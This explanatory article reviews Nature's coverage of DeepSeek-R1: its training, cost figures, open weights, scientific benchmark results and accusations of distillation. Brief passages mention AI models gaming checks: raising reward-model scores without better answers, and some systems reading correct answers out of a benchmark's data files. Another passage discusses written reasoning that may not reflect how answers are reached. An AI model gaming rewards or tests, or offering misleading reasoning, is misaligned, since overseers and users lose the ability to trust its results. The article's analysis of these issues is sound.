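# Elizabeth Gibney's Nature coverage of DeepSeek and scientists' reactions

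## Gibney's reports on DeepSeek and the models they describe

Elizabeth Gibney is a senior physics reporter at the journal *Nature* who also covers artificial intelligence. In January 2025 she wrote two news articles about DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, and its new model DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems in mathematics, science and programming by writing out its steps. R1 cost little to use, anyone could download it, and according to DeepSeek, it matched o1, a model of the same kind from the American company OpenAI. Gibney reported how scientists responded to R1, and she wrote about DeepSeek and its Chinese competitors several more times that year.

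Gibney joined *Nature* in 2013 and writes mostly about physics. Scientific American's *Elizabeth Gibney* page lists stories on subjects ranging from nuclear clocks to particle decays at CERN, and a few on AI, including one on how firmly chatbots resist requests to fabricate a research paper.

### The articles

"China's cheap, open AI model DeepSeek thrills scientists" appeared on 23 January 2025, three days after R1's release. "Scientists flock to DeepSeek: how they're using the blockbuster AI model" followed later that month. The account of both articles here is based on reports by other outlets and by the universities of two scientists featured in the second.

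*Trillion-dollar disruptor* (2025), on the technology site New Atlas, repeated three points from Gibney's first article about scientists' access to R1. DeepSeek had released R1 as an "open weight" model, meaning that anyone could download the numbers that make it work and then study or build on them. The company had not disclosed the full cost of training R1, but it charged users about a thirtieth of what o1 cost to run. It had also made small "distilled" versions for researchers without much computing power. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025), a report from the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, cited Gibney's article in February for the point that researchers could examine the models.

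The second article covered how researchers were using R1. According to ASU Fulton Schools' *Scientists flock to DeepSeek*, a short notice from Arizona State University, they were trying it on hard tasks in fields such as mathematics and neuroscience, and it failed at some tasks they might want it for. It also would not answer politically sensitive questions. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at the university, thought this censorship looked more like a clumsy addition than something built into the system. Ohio State's *Huan Sun's ScienceAgent Makes Nature News* (2025) adds that the article included an interview with Huan Sun, an AI researcher there, who discussed R1's low cost and good performance. The article also covered the use of R1 for data-driven scientific tasks and for training custom reasoning models.

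In July, Gibney (2025) covered Kimi K2, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, in *'Another DeepSeek moment'*. On 17 September she reported on the peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's R1 paper, which *Nature* published that day. Her article also ran in *Scientific American* as *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. *Nature* published *China wants to lead the world on AI regulation* late in 2025.

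*How China created AI model DeepSeek and shocked the world*, a well-known *Nature* article from the same weeks, is by Conroy and Mallapaty (2025), not Gibney. It covers the company's origins. It was online by 30 January, when the University of Technology Sydney posted a link to it (UTS, 2025), and appeared in print on 13 February.

### V3, R1 and the comparison with o1

A large language model, or LLM, is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given the text so far, it computes how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It produces answers, essays and computer code this way. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that store what it has learned.

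DeepSeek-V3 is a general-purpose LLM of this sort. DeepSeek (2024) announced it on 26 December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, but it uses only 37 billion of the parameters for any given token. This design, called a "mixture of experts", saves computation by sending each token through only a few specialised parts of the network. Mercer and colleagues trace the design back to a Google translation system of 2020, and point out that DeepSeek had published its own approach a year before V3.

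A reasoning model is an LLM with further training that leads it to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before it answers. OpenAI introduced the best-known one, o1, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and would place among the top 500 students in the United States in a qualifier for the mathematics Olympiad. DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 on 20 January (New Atlas wrongly gives the 10th), claiming in the first line that its performance was "on par with OpenAI-o1".

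DeepSeek made the comparison itself, but it was also the natural one, because both models spend extra computation on working through a problem and both companies used trial-and-error training. In *Chinese AI Model Shocks the World*, Kambhampati recalled that people in the field had assumed reasoning models "were impossible without significant amounts of resources". He called R1's release by a small, almost unknown firm a shot across the bow.

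On Monday 27 January, shares in Nvidia, the American maker of the chips on which most AI companies depend, fell by 17%, which took nearly $600 billion off its market value. New Atlas called it the biggest daily loss in US market history. *Chinese AI Model Shocks the World* describes investors' fear of a trend towards smaller, cheaper models that would need less electricity, which led them to sell shares in power companies as well as technology firms. By then R1 had been public for a week and V3 for a month. Gibney's first article, which described scientists as thrilled, had come out four days earlier.

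### How DeepSeek trained R1

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model produces an output, a reward scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Emma Jordan, a reinforcement learning researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, contrasted this with older methods in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*. The older methods take a great deal of human labour because people show the model the correct answer and the steps that lead to it, whereas in reinforcement learning they tell it only how well it did.

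*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. The researchers made the first, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model, the version of V3 that had learned to continue text but had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The model generated 16 answers to each question. A simple rule rewarded mathematics answers if the final result matched the known one, and code if it passed a set of tests. A second reward, with equal weight, went to answers that put the working and the result in their proper places, but neither reward depended on the quality of the working.

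The program compares the 16 answers with one another. An answer's "advantage", the number that decides whether training makes it more or less likely, is

A = (the answer's reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation.

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, ignoring the format reward. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to produce the correct answers and less likely to produce the wrong ones, with limits on how far one update can move it. The method is called group relative policy optimization. An older, widely used alternative needs a second model, usually of similar size, to estimate how good each answer is. Comparing answers within a group removes the need for that second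 model and saves the memory and computation it would use.

If all 16 answers are wrong, none is better than the others and the model learns nothing from the question. Kambhampati, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, made this point to Science News, saying that the base model already had to be good enough to produce a right answer somewhere among its attempts. V3's base model met this condition. Guo and colleagues report that accuracy on the 2024 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The answers also grew longer, and the model began to recheck its steps and try other approaches, often after the word "wait".

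However, R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English, and it did poorly at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore built R1 from the same base model in several stages. The team first trained the model to imitate a few thousand examples of reasoning written in a natural, conversational style. They then used reinforcement learning, with an added reward for keeping to one language. Next, they selected some of the resulting model's answers and combined them with ordinary material, such as writing tasks, for another round of imitation. The last stage was more reinforcement learning, which kept the rule-based checks for mathematics and code and added two models that scored answers for helpfulness and safety. The team used those scores only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because with longer training the model may learn to raise its scores without giving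 better answers.

Scores from Guo and colleagues give an idea of what the extra stages achieved:

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| General usefulness (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 87.6 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 71.5 |

R1 became far better at doing what users ask, barely better at the AIME, and somewhat worse on the science questions. The coverage, including Gibney's September article, repeatedly describes R1 as the product of "pure" reinforcement learning. That description fits R1-Zero, but R1 also learned from worked examples, some of which people had helped to prepare.

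Gibney's first article mentioned small versions of R1, which DeepSeek made by distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek trained six smaller existing models on answers from R1 and released them.

Kambhampati doubts that the written steps show how R1 reaches its answers. The reward for a correct result goes to every token that preceded it, including those in detours and dead ends. He told Science News that it is strange to train a system only on outcomes and then believe that "it learned something about the process". The term "reasoning model" is safest when it describes only what such a model writes and which tests it does well on.

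### Company statements, tests and expectations

Gibney's September article, reprinted in Scientific American, opens by reporting that DeepSeek's researchers told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, contrary to what media reports in January had suggested. DeepSeek has not published the training data, so outsiders can judge how plausible this denial is but cannot check it. Sun found it as convincing as anything one could expect in a publication. Lewis Tunstall, a referee who works at Hugging Face, the platform through which DeepSeek distributes its models, told Gibney that he could not be 100% sure. But other laboratories had tried the recipe themselves, which persuaded him that DeepSeek probably did not need OpenAI's outputs.

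One such attempt came within five days of R1's release. Mercer and colleagues describe how researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology took a model of 7 billion parameters, about a hundredth of the size of V3, and trained it by reinforcement learning on just 8,000 mathematics problems. Its AIME score rose from 16.7% to 33.3%. This is evidence from people with no stake in DeepSeek that the method works, but it doesn't show what DeepSeek put into R1.

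Sun and colleagues tested R1 on their own set of data-analysis tasks, where it was not the most accurate model but was among the best for its price. DeepSeek's benchmark scores are weaker evidence because the company ran those tests itself. But R1's weights are public, so anyone with enough hardware can repeat the tests, which nobody outside OpenAI can do with o1's weights. Repeating a test does not show why a model scored highly, though. Kambhampati objects that the answers to a fixed set of problems may have been in a model's training text, in which case memorization is as good an explanation for a high score as problem-solving.

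Much of what scientists told reporters in January was about what they expected to happen. Geoff Webb, a computer scientist at Monash University in Australia, told New Atlas that R1 had the potential to make AI more accessible to researchers around the world, in healthcare among other fields. He also thought that, if DeepSeek's claims were all true, American firms had lost their exclusive control of the technology. It is easy to leave out that condition when repeating his comment, and a forecast that relies on the company's claims then looks like an independent finding.

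The headline of Gibney's July article puts "Another DeepSeek moment" in quotation marks, as a remark that the article reports. *Chinese AI model Kimi K2 marks 'another DeepSeek moment'* (2025), a story in China Daily from the state news agency Xinhua, instead says that the journal *Nature* itself "hailed" the model in those words.

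## What the low training-cost figures measure

The best-known number in the coverage of DeepSeek, about $5.6 million, is an estimate of what it would cost to rent the chips for the single training run that produced V3. It leaves out the further training that made R1 and nearly everything else DeepSeek spends, and it does not determine the price users pay. Some reports confused these amounts. New Atlas, for example, compared the $5.6 million for one training run with the $80 billion that Microsoft planned to spend on AI in all of 2025.

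### The bill for V3 and R1

DeepSeek measures training effort in GPU hours, or hours of work by one AI chip. It used Nvidia's H800, a variant of the H100 with slower links between chips. Nvidia made the H800 for China before US rules stopped its sale there in 2023. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company ran 2,048 of these chips, and each trillion tokens of text took 180,000 GPU hours, or 3.7 days. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so this main stage took 14.8 × 180,000 = 2.664 million GPU hours, or a little under two months. It spent another 119,000 hours training V3 to handle longer texts and 5,000 on post-training, which trains a model to follow instructions. The total is 2.788 million GPU hours, which DeepSeek calculated would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

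The $2 an hour is a rate for converting hours into dollars, not a price DeepSeek paid. The company mostly runs its own data centres, according to *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025).

DeepSeek states in the V3 report that the figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. Gregory Allen made the same point in *Written Testimony* to the science committee of the US House of Representatives, saying that hundreds of experiments had come before the final run, so it was unfair to compare $5 million with the hundreds of millions that American firms need. He also told the committee, mistakenly, that the figure left out post-training, but DeepSeek's table includes the 5,000 hours spent on it. V3's post-training also used outputs from an early model in the R1 series, and the table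 has no entry for making that model.

DeepSeek disclosed the cost of training R1 only in September 2025, in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1*. Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800 GPUs. Training R1 itself took about 80 hours on the same GPUs, and preparing the examples for it to imitate took another 5,000 GPU hours. At $2 per GPU hour, the total is $294,000.

| Stage | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
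|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3: longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| Examples for R1 | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1 | 41,000 | $0.082 million |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5.870 million |

The subheading of Gibney's September article in Scientific American gives $300,000 as DeepSeek's cost of making R1. Gibney is more careful in the text, where she adds about $6 million for the base model. Anyone starting from scratch would have to pay for both, as well as for trial runs. DeepSeek did its trial runs for R1 with a smaller model on older chips and did not include them in the $294,000 figure for R1.

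Many people suspected in January 2025 that DeepSeek had understated the cost of V3. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, checked the number from the model's design in *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so V3 needed about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, operations. To do that in the reported time, the chips had to reach only about 23% of their theoretical speed, so Epoch AI thought the reported cost was, if anything, high. This check depends on the number of tokens, which outsiders cannot verify.

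Before DeepSeek disclosed the cost of R1's extra training, Epoch AI estimated it at about $1 million, more than three times the actual figure. Epoch AI assumed that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning generated about 520 million answers, but DeepSeek's published settings (10,400 steps of 512 answers each) give about 5.3 million. The estimate was about 100 times too high for the number of answers but only about five times too high for the cost of R1-Zero, so the chips must have run much less efficiently than Epoch AI supposed.

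### Why V3 cost less than Llama

New Atlas also compared V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model, which cost an estimated $60 million and used 11 times the computing resources. Both figures follow from the same count of GPU hours. Meta reports 30.84 million H100 hours for the model, which is 11.06 times V3's total and comes to $61.7 million at $2 an hour. The comparison is limited but fair, because it sets one model's training against another's.

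The difference comes almost entirely from V3's mixture-of-experts design. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, which uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, whereas V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion, or 5.5%. Llama therefore does 10.9 times as much arithmetic per token. It was also trained on slightly more text, 15.6 trillion tokens, which brings the ratio of total arithmetic to about 11.5. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives Llama's total as 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Dividing each model's operations by its hours gives about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ per GPU hour for both, so DeepSeek got about as much arithmetic out of each chip as Meta did.

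Each of 58 layers in V3 contains 256 specialised "experts" and one shared expert that processes every token. The layer scores how well a token matches each specialised expert and sends it to the eight with the highest scores. It then adds their outputs, weighted by score, to the shared expert's output. Because the other 248 experts are not used for that token, V3 can store as much as a very large model while doing the arithmetic of a much smaller one, although all 671 billion parameters must still be in memory.

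This design is hard to train because, if the same few experts keep scoring highest, the rest learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. To prevent this, DeepSeek added an adjustable number to each expert's score. It lowered the number after every step in which the expert had too much work and raised it when the expert had too little. The adjustment affects which experts get the token but not how much their outputs count.

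The experts are also on different chips, so the chips must constantly exchange data. Epoch AI calculated that just sending tokens to their experts could take more than 11 days, and that all the exchanges together could take longer than the 55-day run. DeepSeek reduced the delay by having the chips calculate and communicate at the same time, and by having experts on nearby chips work on the same tokens. It also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but quicker to process and use less memory.

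Meta chose a dense model over a mixture of experts because it expected training to be more stable. The $60 million was therefore spent on a more cautious design, in a model that came out five months before V3. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* says V3 matches or beats Llama 3 405B, but describes this as part of a long-running trend in which models need fewer resources each year to reach a given level.

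Dario Amodei tried to quantify that trend in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. He heads Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train nine to twelve months earlier. Amodei estimated that the cost of a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year. He also judged V3 to be somewhat weaker than the American models, which he thought accounted for about another factor of two in cost, so a model like V3 should cost about an eighth as much as its American predecessors. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 cost between a fifth and a sixth of that, so its cost was on the trend or slightly above it. This conclusion depends on the factor of two, which is Amodei's judgment of a rival's product. But he accepted the $6 million figure for V3 at face value, and he called the model's engineering innovations genuine and impressive.

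### What the reinforcement learning method saved

Group relative policy optimization also saved computation by doing without a second model to judge the answers, but this reduced a much smaller bill. In the earlier example, where 4 of 16 answers were right, each right answer had an advantage of +1.73. When only one is right, its advantage is +3.87 and the others get −0.26 each. A rare success on a hard question therefore affects the model more than a success on a question it often gets right.

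The older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses the second model to predict the finished answer's score from a partial answer. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that this is especially hard with reasoning models, which often contradict what they wrote earlier.

The team compared the new method with PPO by training a 16-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. PPO did considerably worse with its usual settings but came close after the researchers tuned one of them. This suggests that the new method's main advantages are convenience and cost, not better answers. R1's extra training cost $294,000 in total. Even if PPO would have doubled that, the new method saved only about $300,000, while the training costs of V3 and Llama differed by $56 million.

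### What DeepSeek spends as a company

Patel and colleagues objected that quoting $6 million as the cost of V3 was like giving the price of one component as the price of a whole product. They believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H800. They estimated the capital cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion and their operating cost at $944 million, and were confident the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. DeepSeek had about 150 employees and reportedly offered some candidates more than $1.3 million.

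Those sums are not the cost of V3 or R1 either. DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it, and the two companies use them for trading, serving users and research. V3's training run used 2,048 chips, about 4% of the supposed total, for less than two months.

Amodei also used the figure of 50,000 chips. He valued them at about $1 billion and concluded that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American AI companies. He guessed that the largest of those companies had two to three times as many chips. Amodei took his breakdown of the chips from SemiAnalysis and warned that he could not be sure the reports were true, so his use of the figure does not independently support the SemiAnalysis estimate.

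Neither estimate isolates the computing that went into developing a model before its final run, which would be the most useful figure here. DeepSeek has not disclosed it. For other companies, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs made up 9.6% of spending on research computing at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at another, MiniMax. If DeepSeek's share was in the same range, the $5.87 million for V3 and R1 would imply between $26 million and $61 million of research computing. This is a rough guide at best, because the percentages cover all the models a company released in about a year and have wide margins of error. It also excludes salaries.

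### Did DeepSeek learn from American models?

DeepSeek may also have kept its costs low by training on a stronger model's answers, which lets a company skip some of the work of finding out how to produce them. According to Scientific American, media reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had done this with R1. Patel and colleagues also thought that some of DeepSeek's data came from OpenAI's models, while Amodei took no position.

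DeepSeek denied this to the referees of its paper. In its favour, o1 showed users only its final answers, so DeepSeek could not simply collect the full chains of thought. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the training text for V3's base model as ordinary web pages and e-books, with no AI-written text added on purpose, but acknowledges that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. The base model may therefore have learned from those models indirectly, as most other LLMs trained on the web have.

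Huan Sun and Lewis Tunstall both largely accepted DeepSeek's denial, but they were speaking in September 2025, before the most serious accusations. Tunstall argued from other laboratories' success with reinforcement learning, which is good evidence of what the method can do but weaker evidence of what DeepSeek did.

By March 2026, Anthropic had accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI of distilling its Claude models. Denain and Wu report that Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than to either of the other two companies.

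Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), went further in a joint advisory in September. They accused DeepSeek of running organised campaigns since at least 2024 to extract reasoning and other abilities from American models, and of using the results to train both V3 and R1. They also named five other Chinese companies and said the six had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

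If the agencies are right, DeepSeek's account of its training is at best incomplete. DeepSeek's denial to the referees was about reasoning examples from OpenAI, so it would not cover material from Claude or Gemini. The agencies may have evidence that the referees could not see, but they belong to a government competing with China over AI. Their summary also gives no separate total for DeepSeek.

The agencies accept that distillation is legitimate in itself. They object to its scale, and to companies using intermediaries to get around American firms' terms of use and geographic restrictions. In their view, distillation is central to how the six companies develop AI and makes training a leading model cheaper and much quicker.

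Even if the accusation is true, it hardly changes the $5.6 million figure. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of the text that V3 learned from, so distillation on this scale could not have replaced pre-training, which accounts for nearly all of the bill. It could have mattered a great deal later on, since the roughly 805,000 examples that R1 learned to imitate in its main round of fine-tuning came to only 4.3 billion tokens. Copied answers would mostly have saved DeepSeek the cost of research and data preparation, which its published figures largely leave out. The figure could therefore be accurate for the chips and still understate the cost of building such a model without help from a stronger one.

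### What users pay

R1 launched at $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, according to *DeepSeek Debrief* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025). S&P Global gives o1's prices as $15 and $60. Both are about 27 times R1's, which fits the "one-30th" in Gibney's first article. An answer of 10,000 tokens, including the reasoning, would cost a user about 2 cents with R1 and 60 cents with o1.

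A price depends on the company's profit margin as well as what the service costs to run. Epoch AI attributed most of the price difference to OpenAI's large margin and DeepSeek's very small one, though it could not rule out that R1 was also more efficient. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers.

They also described a technical reason for the low price. While a model writes, it keeps data about all the earlier tokens in memory, and the amount grows with the length of the text. In V2, the predecessor of V3, DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, which compresses this data. It cuts the memory needed by about 93%, so the company needs less hardware for each user. But Google had released a considerably cheaper reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, in December 2024, a month before R1, and it attracted far less attention.

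## Open weights and how R1 did in scientists' hands

Anyone can download and run a model with open weights, such as R1. OpenAI's o1 is closed, so users can send questions to the company's computers and receive answers, but they cannot download the model. The developer of a fully open-source model also releases the training code and either the training data or enough detail about it for a skilled person to build an equivalent. DeepSeek calls V3 "open-source" in *DeepSeek-R1*, but by this standard V3 and R1 are open-weight models.

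Along with R1's weights, DeepSeek released R1-Zero, the six distilled models and a paper on its method. It put R1 under the MIT licence, which lets people use, modify and sell the model, and it allowed them to train other models on R1's answers. Other laboratories could try the method on their own data, as the Hong Kong team did, but DeepSeek did not release its training data, so they could not rebuild R1 or search its training text for test questions.

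### Running R1 in a laboratory

The most immediate benefit of having the weights is privacy. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, a multicentre medical study, notes that closed models usually require hospitals to send data to an outside company, whereas a hospital can run DeepSeek's models on its own machines and fine-tune them cheaply. Running the models locally removes one common obstacle, but the study goes too far in calling this "intrinsically compliant" with privacy rules, since a hospital can also leak data from its own servers.

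A downloaded model also stays the same, so a second team can repeat an experiment on exactly the version the first team used. This is harder with a model reached over the internet. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine models on nine sets of tasks, found that some providers replaced a model's weights without notice under the same name. Services that pass requests on to several hosts could also supply versions with differently rounded weights under one name. That can happen to an open model too, so a laboratory can be sure of the version only if it keeps its own copy.

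Few laboratories could run the full R1, however. At one byte each, its 671 billion weights alone take up 671 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a standard server with eight H800 chips. A laboratory with one such server would have to round the weights further, buy a second server, or pay a company to host the model, which open weights allow any company to do.

This is why the distilled versions mattered. They have between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters and are based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models. At one byte per weight, the 8-billion-parameter version needs about 8 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the distilled models did better than the original instruction-following versions of the same models. But they are different models from R1, and a result from one is weak evidence about the others. *Locally-deployed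 vs. cloud-based AI in healthcare* sensibly treats the 8-billion-parameter version and the full R1 as separate models in its comparison.

By September 2025, according to Scientific American, people had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times, more than any other open-weight model on the platform. This shows great interest but doesn't give the number of users, because one laboratory may download a model many times, and people who use R1 through a website or a hosting company don't download it at all.

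### DeepSeek's scores and the limits it listed

DeepSeek tested R1 mostly on questions with known answers. These are some of the scores from its paper:

| Test | Task | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 competition mathematics problems | 97.3% |
| Codeforces | Programming contests, ranked against people | 96.3rd percentile |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry | 71.5% |
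| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults in published software | 49.2% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 30.1% |

R1 did best in mathematics and contest programming, where programs can check answers quickly and so provide the most feedback for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each check takes so long, and it acknowledges that R1 was not much better than V3 there. The SimpleQA score is a reason for caution about using R1 as a reference work, since reasoning at length does not supply a fact that the model never learned.

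The paper also lists practical limits. R1 could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator, and it was worse than existing models at producing output in a fixed structure. It sometimes wrote far too much in response to easy questions. It might also reason and answer in English when a question was in a language other than Chinese or English. R1 was sensitive to the wording of a request, and its answers were consistently worse when the request included worked examples, a common way to help an LLM. DeepSeek advised users to describe the problem directly and specify the format they wanted.

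### R1 on scientific work

Scientists spend much of their time on tasks unlike exam questions, such as cleaning data and writing code to analyse it. *ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests models on this kind of work. Huan Sun, whom Gibney interviewed about R1, is a senior author. The team took 102 tasks from 44 peer-reviewed publications in bioinformatics, computational chemistry, geography, and psychology and neuroscience, and had nine specialists check them. For each task, the model gets an instruction and a description of the data, and must write a complete Python program.

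In one task, the program has to learn from a set of drugs called ClinTox to predict whether a drug is toxic and whether US regulators have approved it. It passes if it scores at least 0.77 on drugs it has not seen, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that it ranks every positive case above every negative one. Another task asks for a map of gaps in the coverage of Toronto's fire stations. An LLM grades the map by comparing it with a correct one. Chen and colleagues had noticed some systems reading the correct answers from the data files, so they replaced those answers with dummy values.

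This is the test on which Sun, speaking in September 2025, ranked R1 among the best models for its cost. Kapoor and colleagues, who include Sun, report that R1 solved 24 of the 102 tasks (23.5%), while OpenAI's o3 solved 33.3%. R1's cost depends on the prices assumed. An earlier version of the leaderboard's page on DeepSeek R1 assumed $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.80 per million output tokens. At those prices the whole test cost $1.87, and R1 was on the "Pareto frontier", the line joining the models with the best accuracy for a given budget. The published paper uses the prices of Together.ai, a hosting company, which were $3 and $7. The same result then cost $18.24, and R1 fell off the frontier because o3 did better for $11.69. The public *ScienceAgentBench* leaderboard also gives the higher cost and ranks R1 ninth.

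Both prices differ from the one DeepSeek charged in January 2025. The two totals imply that R1 read about 1.5 million tokens and wrote about 2 million, which would have cost about $5 at that price. OpenAI's o4-mini did better for $3.95, but it came out three months after R1. The fairer comparison is with o1-preview, the early version of o1. Chen and colleagues tested it in 2024 at about 64 cents a task, or $65 for all 102. It solved 42.2% of the tasks, though they counted the best of three attempts at each and R1 had only one. Sun's judgement therefore holds up well for early 2025, but it was out of date within months for anyone who could use the newer closed models.

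R1 did much worse on tasks that required it to operate a computer. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a peer-reviewed 2026 conference paper, includes a test that gives a model the code behind a published paper and asks it to install the software, run it and answer questions about the results. The January version of R1 succeeded on 3 of 45 papers, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on 23. On SciCode, which asks for code to solve research problems in the natural sciences, a revised R1 from May 2025 solved none of 65 problems, although the best models solved only 9%.

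Part of the difference seems to come from the software around the model, called the scaffold. DeepSeek got its 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified with a scaffold called Agentless, which takes the model through a fixed series of steps. Kapoor and colleagues tested R1 on 50 of the same problems with a scaffold that lets the model choose its own commands, and R1 solved none. A March 2025 version of V3 solved 24% under the same conditions. On ScienceAgentBench, where the scaffold only runs the model's program and returns the result so the model can correct it, R1 scored 23.5% and V3 scored 15.7%. R1's long reasoning seems to have helped when other software handled the tools, but to have helped little when R1 had to use them itself, which fits the first limit on DeepSeek's list.

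These scores are now out of date. In August 2026, Terminal-Bench released a harder set of 70 tasks from researchers' own work, and the best model at the time completed 30% of them. By October, Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* page listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 68.1%. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 15.7% on the same set, at less than a tenth of Astra's cost.

Medical researchers tested DeepSeek's models more than most other researchers did. *Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine*, a review of this work, counted 283 comparisons with other LLMs, of which DeepSeek did better in 126, worse in 73, and neither clearly better nor worse in 84. But the reviewers rated two-thirds of the evidence as low quality and only 6.8% as high quality, and they found no prospective clinical trials, in which doctors would use the model on new patients and record the results. The count also covers DeepSeek's models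 in general, not just R1. These findings suggest that the models were competitive with other LLMs on medical questions, but they don't yet justify relying on the models in treatment.

### Whether the written reasoning shows how R1 works

R1 displays everything it writes before its answer, often several pages, so researchers could study its working in a way they couldn't with o1. For example, *Medical reasoning in LLMs* (Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar, 2025) compared this text with the reasoning of medical experts. The text may not show how the model actually thinks, however.

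Subbarao Kambhampati made the opposite case briefly to Science News and fully in a paper with his group. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) argues that the text resembles a person's scratch work because the model learned from text that people wrote. When R1 writes "aha", it only adds a word to the text used for its next step, whereas a person who writes "aha" has usually just realized something.

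Their main evidence comes from small models trained to solve mazes. Each training example contained a maze, the steps a standard search algorithm took to solve it, and the resulting path. The algorithm follows strict rules, so the researchers could check every step that a trained model wrote, which is hard to do with R1's rambling English. They found only a loose connection between valid steps and a correct path. They then trained models on examples with swapped steps, so that each maze came with the steps for a different one. These models found the correct path at least as often as those trained on the right steps. Finally, the group applied the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek used for R1. The models solved more mazes, but their steps did not necessarily become more valid, and the steps from models trained on swapped examples remained mostly wrong.

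This shows that written steps can improve a model's answers without correctly describing how to reach them, but not that R1's steps are like this. The maze models were far smaller and learned a single task, and a model trained on a huge range of human text may depend more on what its steps mean. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that parts of such a model's steps may make sense to a reader as reasoning, but they object that the reader cannot count on this.

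They also use R1 itself as evidence, less convincingly, writing that accuracy fell when DeepSeek trained the model to produce readable reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the AIME score dropped from 77.9% for R1-Zero to 59.0% at the first stage of R1, and attributes the drop to having too few examples. But the finished R1 scored 79.8%. Better evidence is DeepSeek's separate finding that rewarding the model for keeping to one language slightly worsened its performance.

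The group's experiment with users may matter more to working scientists than the mazes. Participants saw a model's answers with or without its reasoning and could not check the answers. Those who saw the reasoning, or a summary of it, trusted the answers more whether they were right or wrong, so they accepted more wrong ones. Kambhampati and colleagues recommend checking the answer itself. The reasoning can still help, since a mathematician can verify a proof line by line without knowing how its author came up with it.

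### Political questions

Kambhampati had the impression that R1's political censorship was a clumsy addition, ASU Fulton Schools reported. Whether he was right matters to laboratories that download the model. They would avoid a separate filter that runs on DeepSeek's website, but if R1 learned to refuse during training, the refusals would come with the weights and the laboratories would have to fine-tune the model to remove them.

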